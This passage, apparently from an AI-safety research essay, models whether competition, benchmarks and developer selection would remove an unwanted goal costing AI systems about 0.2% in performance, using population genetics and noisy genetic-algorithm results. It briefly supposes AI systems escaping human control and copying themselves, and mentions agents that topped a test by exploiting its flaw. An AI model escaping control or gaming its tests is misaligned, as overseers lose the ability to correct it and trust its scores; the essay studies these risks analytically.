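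More recent work finds a similar effect when the numbers of two types fluctuate separately. In *Asynchronous abundance fluctuations can drive giant genotype frequency fluctuations*, selection can't efficiently favor the better type until its advantage exceeds about (δ/2)·log(δNe), where δ is the strength of the separate fluctuations, not a difference in scores. With δ at 0.01 and Ne at 10,000, the advantage must exceed about 2%, compared with 0.01% under the classical 1/Ne threshold. AI suppliers surely fluctuate separately, since each has its own launches and outages, so the classical threshold probably makes selection look more sensitive than it is.

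Fixation can also take a long time. A disadvantage of 0.2% per round takes about 1,100 rounds to reduce a variant's share from half to a tenth. If each round is a new generation of models and there are a few each year, that would take centuries. Automated systems that copied and tested themselves every hour could complete as many rounds in under seven weeks.

### Selection by people

Like genes, most AI systems so far don't choose their successors. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection would make AI systems selfish. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, because systems vary, some do better than others, and later systems inherit features of earlier ones. But they compare it to the domestication of animals, where people decide which individuals reproduce,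 since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself.

Boudry and Friederich argue against the claim about selfishness and don't discuss small overheads, but their comparison of breeding with natural selection matters here because breeders select only on what they can perceive. They quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ. A wild antelope that wastes 0.2% of its energy has 0.2% less to live on, whether or not anyone notices. A farmer who chooses sheep by their wool will keep a sheep with the same defect unless it affects the wool.

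Detection matters more for AI systems than for wild animals, because people who know about an overhead can remove it or decide that it is worth keeping, as OpenAI did with its safety checks. An overhead they don't know about can affect their choices only by slightly changing scores, prices and profits.

Darwin placed "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best and gradually change the breed without meaning to, between deliberate breeding and natural selection. A developer who always releases the higher-scoring model does much the same. Over many rounds, this could remove a goal that hurts performance even if nobody had identified it, but only if the goal lowered the scores.

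Boudry and Friederich also quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems with "even a slight edge in serving us better" to multiply from one generation to the next. His argument is close to the selection essay's, with human approval in place of general capability. He is right about the direction of selection, but its strength for an edge of 0.2 points depends on factors his scenario leaves open: how often people compare systems, how noisy the comparisons are, and whether people act on tiny leads.

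Inheritance among AI systems is also messier than among animals. Boudry and Friederich point out that companies borrow ideas from one another and make large changes at once, which tangles the lines of descent. This could hinder or help the spread of a goal that lowers performance. A developer who takes only a rival's training method may leave the goal behind, while one who builds on another company's open weights gets the goal too. If those weights are 5 points better than the alternatives, a loss of 0.2 points from the goal won't stop them from spreading.

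Breeders have had the same trouble with traits they couldn't see. Before modern genetics, they didn't know how inheritance worked at the molecular level, and Boudry and Friederich note that breeding sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. People can often correct a problem that large once they find it, but they would have kept planting a potato that yielded 0.2% less than it could have.

This changes if AI systems escape human control and start copying themselves, which Boudry and Friederich compare to domestic animals going feral. Such systems would compete directly for computing time and money. An overhead would slow their copying whether or not anyone had measured it, just as wasted energy slows the antelope's reproduction, although drift could still outweigh a disadvantage smaller than 1/Ne. Boudry and Friederich doubt that highly intelligent systems would leave their development to this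 process, and expect them to plan their own improvements. Such a system might look for waste in its own weights, and would then face the same problem as its human developers in detecting a 0.2% difference.

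## Whether more competitors make a small cost matter

The number of competitors probably affects whether a small overhead matters, because the threshold for near neutrality, 1/Ne (where Ne is the effective population size), falls as the population grows. Luck may outweigh a given disadvantage in a pool of 100 systems but hardly matter in a pool of 10,000. This casts doubt on the counter-claim that an overhead too small to measure is nearly neutral however many competitors there are. How much extra competitors reduce the role of luck depends on whether luck is independent in each contest or shared across many.

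### The chance that the lean type takes over

Suppose a pool has N systems, half of them lean and half costly. In each contest, a lean system and a costly one attempt a fresh set of tasks, and a copy of the winner replaces the loser. The lean system wins with probability p. Contests between two systems of the same type don't change the number of each type, so we can ignore them.

Each contest adds one lean system with probability p or removes one with probability 1 − p. The number of lean systems therefore follows a random walk, which stops at N, when the lean type has taken over, or at zero. Let u(i) be the chance that the lean type takes over when it has i systems. After the next contest it will have i + 1 or i − 1, so

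u(i) = p·u(i + 1) + (1 − p)·u(i − 1).

Rearranging gives

u(i + 1) − u(i) = r·[u(i) − u(i − 1)], where r = (1 − p)/p.

Each additional lean system adds r times as much to the chance as the one before it. Summing these steps, with u(0) = 0 and u(N) = 1, gives u(i) = (1 − r^i)/(1 − r^N). For an even split, i = N/2, and this simplifies to

u(N/2) = 1/(1 + r^(N/2)).

If p is even slightly above one half, r is below 1 and r^(N/2) shrinks towards zero as N grows. The lean type is then almost certain to take over a large enough pool.

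The table applies the formula to two forms of the 0.2% overhead, with 500 tasks per system in each contest. If the overhead directly lowers success by 0.2 points, the lean system has a 52.75% chance of winning. An overhead that uses 0.2% of a fixed compute budget lowers success by only about 0.014 points, so the lean system's chance of winning is about 50.2%.

| Systems in the pool | Lean type takes over: direct loss of 0.2 points | Lean type takes over: 0.2% of a fixed compute budget |
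|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 51% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 60% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 98% |

So the counter-claim is wrong when the noise is independent. Neither overhead is detectable in a single contest, but the lean type nearly always takes over a pool of 1,000.

A larger pool makes the result more certain but doesn't make it come sooner. If every system has one contest per round, the ratio of lean to costly systems grows by about 5.5% a round under the direct loss. After 20 rounds, about 75% of the systems will be lean, whether the pool has a thousand systems or a million. Under the fixed-budget loss, about 52% will be.

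Extra competitors help because they bring extra tests. The pool size required for a 95% chance of takeover is about 54 systems under the direct loss and about 740 under the fixed-budget loss, growing in inverse proportion to the advantage. The number of contests between unlike systems grows with the inverse square of the advantage, from about 440 to about 83,000. This is the same 190-fold increase as in a direct test of the two systems.

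The starting share of lean systems also matters. If every system carries the overhead and one lean system appears, its chance of taking over under the direct loss is about 10%, whether the pool has 100 systems or a million. Under the fixed-budget loss, its chance is about 1.4% in a pool of 100 and 0.8% in a very large one. A large pool protects lean systems if they are already common, but it does not protect a lone new one.

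### Search algorithms with noisy scores

Computer scientists face the same problem when they search for good designs using unreliable scores. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the ones that score better, and combines parts of them into new candidates. Lobo (2011), in *Idealized Dynamic Population Sizing for Uniformly Scaled Problems*, describes how the random walk above models these algorithms. In Lobo's example, the better component wins 51% of contests and starts with half the population. That component takes over the population about 55% of the time with 10 candidates and more than 99.99% of the time with 1,000.

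Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988), in *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments*, examined how to divide a fixed amount of scoring effort between testing more candidates and scoring each one more accurately. In some cases, less accurate scoring made the search more efficient. Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, explain that a large population contains many similar candidates, so lucky and unlucky scores tend to cancel out. They cite a proof that noise has no effect in an infinite population if candidates leave copies in proportion to their scores. Results for finite populations conflict. Some researchers found that enlarging the population was a better use of the same scoring effort than scoring candidates repeatedly, while others, working with a different kind of algorithm, found the opposite.

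*The Benefit of Sex in Noisy Evolutionary Search* (Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues, 2015) studies the compact genetic algorithm on the task of finding a string of n ones. A string's score is the number of ones it contains plus random noise. The algorithm stores only the frequency of ones at each position, starting at one half. At each step it draws two strings using those frequencies and scores both. Wherever the strings differ, it shifts the frequency by 1/K towards the higher-scoring string's value, so K acts as the population size.

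Friedrich and colleagues proved that this algorithm finds the right string in a reasonable number of steps at any level of noise if K is large enough. The K it needs grows roughly in proportion to the variance of the noise. In experiments with strings of 100 bits, it needed to score candidates about a tenth as many times as a simpler method that scored each candidate repeatedly before choosing.

A large population wasn't enough for every algorithm, though. Friedrich and colleagues also studied one that only mutates strings, without combining them, and removes the lowest scorer at each step. They proved that, even with a very large population, it almost certainly fails to find the best string in any reasonable time once the variance of the noise reaches n³ for strings of n bits. For 100 bits, that variance means a standard deviation of 1,000 on a score that runs from 0 to 100. Close to the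 best string, most mutations are harmful. With that much noise, the algorithm removes good strings almost as often as bad ones, so harmful mutations accumulate faster than selection can remove them.

AI systems could have a similar problem if copying is imperfect. Suppose 1% of lean systems acquire the unwanted goal each round, perhaps because developers train them further. Under the direct loss, selection would hold the costly type at about 18% of a large pool. Under the fixed-budget loss, the lean type's advantage is only about 0.4% a round, less than the 1% it loses, so the costly type would take over a pool of any size.

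The other components of a candidate also add noise. A good component can lose to a worse one because the rest of its solution is poor. Goldberg, Deb and Clark, in *Genetic Algorithms, Noise, and the Sizing of Populations*, call this collateral noise and calculate how large a population must be to overcome it. Genetic algorithms reduce the problem by recombining solutions, so that each component is tested alongside many different ones.

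Lobo points out that collateral noise shrinks during a search as the population settles on the same choices for the other components, which makes the remaining differences easier to detect. An overhead of 0.2 points might likewise matter more once AI systems no longer differ by several points for other reasons.

### When a thousand competitors behave like ten

The takeover formula assumes that every system has a similar chance of leaving copies. The effective population size, Ne, can be far smaller than N when a few systems leave most of the copies. In a pool where each system leaves one copy on average, Ne is roughly N divided by the variance in the number of copies. In the pairwise contests, each system leaves either no copies or two, so the variance is 1 and Ne equals N.

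Suppose instead that in each round 10 of 1,000 systems become popular, for reasons that have little to do with quality, and each leaves 100 copies. The variance in copies per system is 99, so the effective size, Ne, is about 10. If the lean type's advantage per round is unchanged, its chance of taking over is 63% under the direct loss and 51% under the fixed-budget loss, the same as in a pool of ten. A more extreme case is the Pacific oyster, whose effective population size can be about a millionth of the number of oysters.

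An occasional drop in population size has a similar effect, because the long-run Ne is the harmonic mean of the sizes in each round, which depends mostly on the smallest ones. If a developer keeps 1,000 variants of an agent for nine rounds but builds the release in the tenth from only ten of them, Ne over the ten rounds is about 92.

### Errors that every contest shares

*From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Mechanism for Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022), like most work on noisy search, assumes that the random noise is new each time a candidate is scored, because otherwise one exceptionally lucky score could mislead the algorithm for the rest of its run. Public leaderboards often don't meet this assumption. A developer runs a model once, and buyers rely on that score for months, whether it was lucky or unlucky.

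Jin and Branke describe a related difficulty with approximate scoring, in which a model predicts how good a candidate is because measuring it properly would take too long. The model's errors are fixed once it is built, so scoring a candidate again gives the same error, and only measuring the candidate properly can correct it. A benchmark approximates customers' work in much the same way.

Suppose every contest uses the same benchmark, and its flaws shift the measured gap between the lean and costly types. The shift could favour either type, and its standard deviation is 1 point. In a large pool the independent noise averages out, and the type with the higher average score on the benchmark takes over. The lean type is truly better by 0.2 points, so it takes over with probability Φ(0.2/1), or 58%. This probability is about the same for a thousand systems as for a billion.

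Adding benchmarks would help, unlike adding competitors. If the contests were spread over 25 benchmarks with independent flaws, the standard deviation of the average shift would be 0.2 points and the lean type would take over about 84% of the time. If the benchmarks had copied tasks from one another or shared a biased grader, they would have the effect of fewer than 25 independent benchmarks.

The choice of tasks can be a shared error too. A goal that ruins one task in every 500 has a 37% chance of ruining none of the tasks in a fixed set of 500. If every selector used the same set and the goal ruined none of its tasks, neither type would have an advantage, and drift alone would decide the outcome. The type with the goal, starting with half the pool, would then take over half the time. Its overall chance of taking over is therefore at least about 18%, whatever the size of the pool.

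### Conditions that keep changing

Shared luck can also vary over time. Users may bring more programming work one month and more casual questions the next, and a goal that lowers performance on programming might do no harm on casual questions, or even help. These shifts affect every system of the same type together, so a larger pool doesn't average them out.

Suppose the ratio of lean to costly systems grows by 0.4% in a typical round, but changes in conditions move it a further 5% up or down (one standard deviation). After 100 rounds, a very large pool that started evenly split has about a 79% chance of containing more lean than costly systems. Drift causes swings of similar size in a pool of about 1,600 systems. In larger pools, changes in conditions cause most of the variation, so adding competitors makes little difference. Adding rounds still makes a lean majority more likely, as long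 as good and bad conditions keep alternating.

Cvijovic, Good and colleagues (2015) found in *Fate of a mutation in a fluctuating environment* that changing conditions make selection less efficient in a wide range of cases. Even when a mutation goes through many changes before it spreads or dies out, its average effect doesn't necessarily determine its fate. Selection may fail to distinguish mutations that are substantially helpful on average from ones that are substantially harmful on average.

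The average can also be a poor summary of what selection did. Song and Zhang (2023), in *Effective fitness under fluctuating selection with genetic drift*, simulated a population of 1,000 in which a mutant had a 1% advantage until it made up 99% of the population, and a 10% disadvantage after that. The mutant took over, although its average fitness was below that of the original type. Selection favored it for most of its rise, and drift outweighed the disadvantage when only a few of the original type were left.

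A large population can even make things worse for the type with the better average. McEnany and Good (2026), in *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments*, modelled populations so large that many helpful mutations compete at once. In some of their simulations, mutations that helped in one environment and did less well in another were 10 to 100 times as likely to take over as mutations with the same average effect in both. A lineage that grows quickly in a good period produces its next improvement sooner and keeps it when conditions worsen, so the early gain compounds. In smaller populations, where mutations mostly spread one at a time, the steadier mutations often did better.

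AI systems might follow this pattern if success attracts further improvements. A system that happened to suit programmers during a surge in programming could gain users, revenue and outside tools that would still help it a year later, and a 0.2% overhead would hardly reduce these gains. This is only an analogy, because McEnany and Good modelled organisms that inherit all their mutations together, whereas developers can copy one another's improvements.

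Experiments with yeast support the general effect. In *Fluctuating Environments Maintain Genetic Diversity through Neutral Fitness Effects and Balancing Selection*, Abdul-Rahman, Tranchina and Gresham (2021) grew about 4,000 strains together for 240 hours, or some 40 generations. Each strain lacked a different gene. Some cultures were always short of carbon, some were always short of nitrogen, and some switched between the two every 30 hours. A few very fit strains quickly dominated the constant cultures, and diversity fell. The switching cultures kept far more of their diversity, and many of their strains had little overall advantage or disadvantage. Some strains rose and fell with the switches, so their large short-term gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

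Changing conditions don't always weaken selection. *Genomics of cellular proliferation in periodic environmental fluctuations* reports strong selection among yeast mutants when the salt level changed quickly and at strictly regular intervals. When changing conditions do weaken selection, the effect is sometimes modest. In *Seasonal fluctuations in fitness result in severe reductions in effective population size*, simulated seasons reduced the Ne of fruit flies by about 50%. Halving the Ne of a pool of 1,000 would lower the lean type's chance under the fixed-budget loss from 98% to 88%.

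### Selectors who ignore small gaps

Jin and Branke describe algorithms that replace a parent only if its offspring scores better by at least a set margin. The margin is meant to prevent mistakes caused by noise. Buyers do something similar when they treat small gaps as ties. Whether such a margin keeps a system with a small overhead from being replaced depends on how accurate the scores are.

With a 3-point margin and scores from 500 tasks, the lean system has a 51.6% chance of winning each contest, which is enough for its type to take over a pool of 100 about 96% of the time. If scores had no measurement error, every contest would be a tie, and the lean type's chance of taking over would be 50% in a pool of any size.

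Requiring a statistically significant lead makes replacements rarer but more often correct. In a pool of ten, the lean type would take over the pool 83% of the time, compared with 63% when the higher score always wins. But the takeover would need about 410 contests on average instead of 24, and newer models would probably replace the whole pool first.

### Picking the best of many

Developers often score many candidate systems once and keep the one with the highest score. This is the most extreme form of unequal success, because all the copies come from one system and the competition ends after one round.

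On 500 tasks with a 70% success rate, chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 2 points. Suppose half the candidates are lean and the other half have the direct loss of 0.2 points, but they are otherwise equally good. The table shows how much luck raises the winner's score on average and how often the winner is lean.

| Candidates | Average luck in the winning score | Winner is lean |
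|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 points | 54% |
| 100 | 5.1 points | 56% |
| 1,000 | 6.6 points | 58% |
| 10,000 | 7.9 points | 59% |

The chance that the winner is lean rises extremely slowly with the number of candidates. It is 56% with 100 candidates, and reaching 65% would take several billion. If 100 systems instead competed in repeated pairs, they would all end up lean 99.6% of the time, because repeated contests keep producing new evidence. The single round uses only 500 attempts per candidate and then discards every system but one.

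The overhead has even less effect on which candidate wins when the candidates also differ in other ways. If luck and real differences together gave their scores a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 2, the best of 1,000 would be lean only about 53% of the time. With more candidates, there are also more chances for one to win by exploiting a flaw in the test, as the top-scoring agents did in the flight-delay experiment.

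A developer can reduce the role of luck by retesting the 20 highest scorers on new tasks. This helps identify the best of the 20, but the second test must be very large for a 0.2-point difference to affect the choice much.

### A few developers and thousands of agent variants

Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. With ten competitors and the direct loss, the lean type would have a 63% chance of taking over even under the ideal conditions of the takeover formula, and real conditions are much less favourable. If other differences between the companies' models had a standard deviation of 5 points and were redrawn at random for every contest, the lean type's chance would fall to about 55%.

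In practice, a company with better data or more compute keeps that advantage from one model to the next, so whatever goals its models have tend to spread with it. The companies also report scores on many of the same public benchmarks and release only a few major models a year. If the overhead is only extra compute, it affects growth by about 0.2% a year, and ten suppliers are far too few for selection to outweigh drift. With so few competitors and rounds, the counter-claim is close to right at this level.

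A developer that runs thousands of variants of an agent is much closer to the conditions in which the number of competitors matters, because software can create the variants, test them and copy the winners without waiting for a new model. With 1,000 variants, fresh tasks in every contest and one round an hour, even the fixed-budget loss would reduce the type with that loss from half the pool to about 1% in about 48 days.

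However, those 48 days include about 570 million task attempts, which would cost roughly $250 million at the token use and price in the earlier SWE-bench example. Nobody would pay that to remove a 0.2% overhead unless the compute bill were enormous. The cost would be much lower if the contests used work that customers were already paying for. A service with 10 million tasks a day would supply enough in about two months, provided it could grade the results automatically and keep the two types running throughout.

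Many developers would save money by reusing one set of test tasks and keeping only the best few variants. The process then has a shared error and a small effective population size (Ne), so it loses most of the benefit of having 1,000 variants.

The variants must also differ in the feature that causes the overhead. Variants of an agent often have different prompts, tools and scaffolds but the same underlying model. Selection among them could remove a wasteful instruction from a prompt, but it could not remove an unwanted goal in the model's weights, because every variant would have it. Selection could act against the goal only when the developer compared different models, and there are far fewer models than agent variants.
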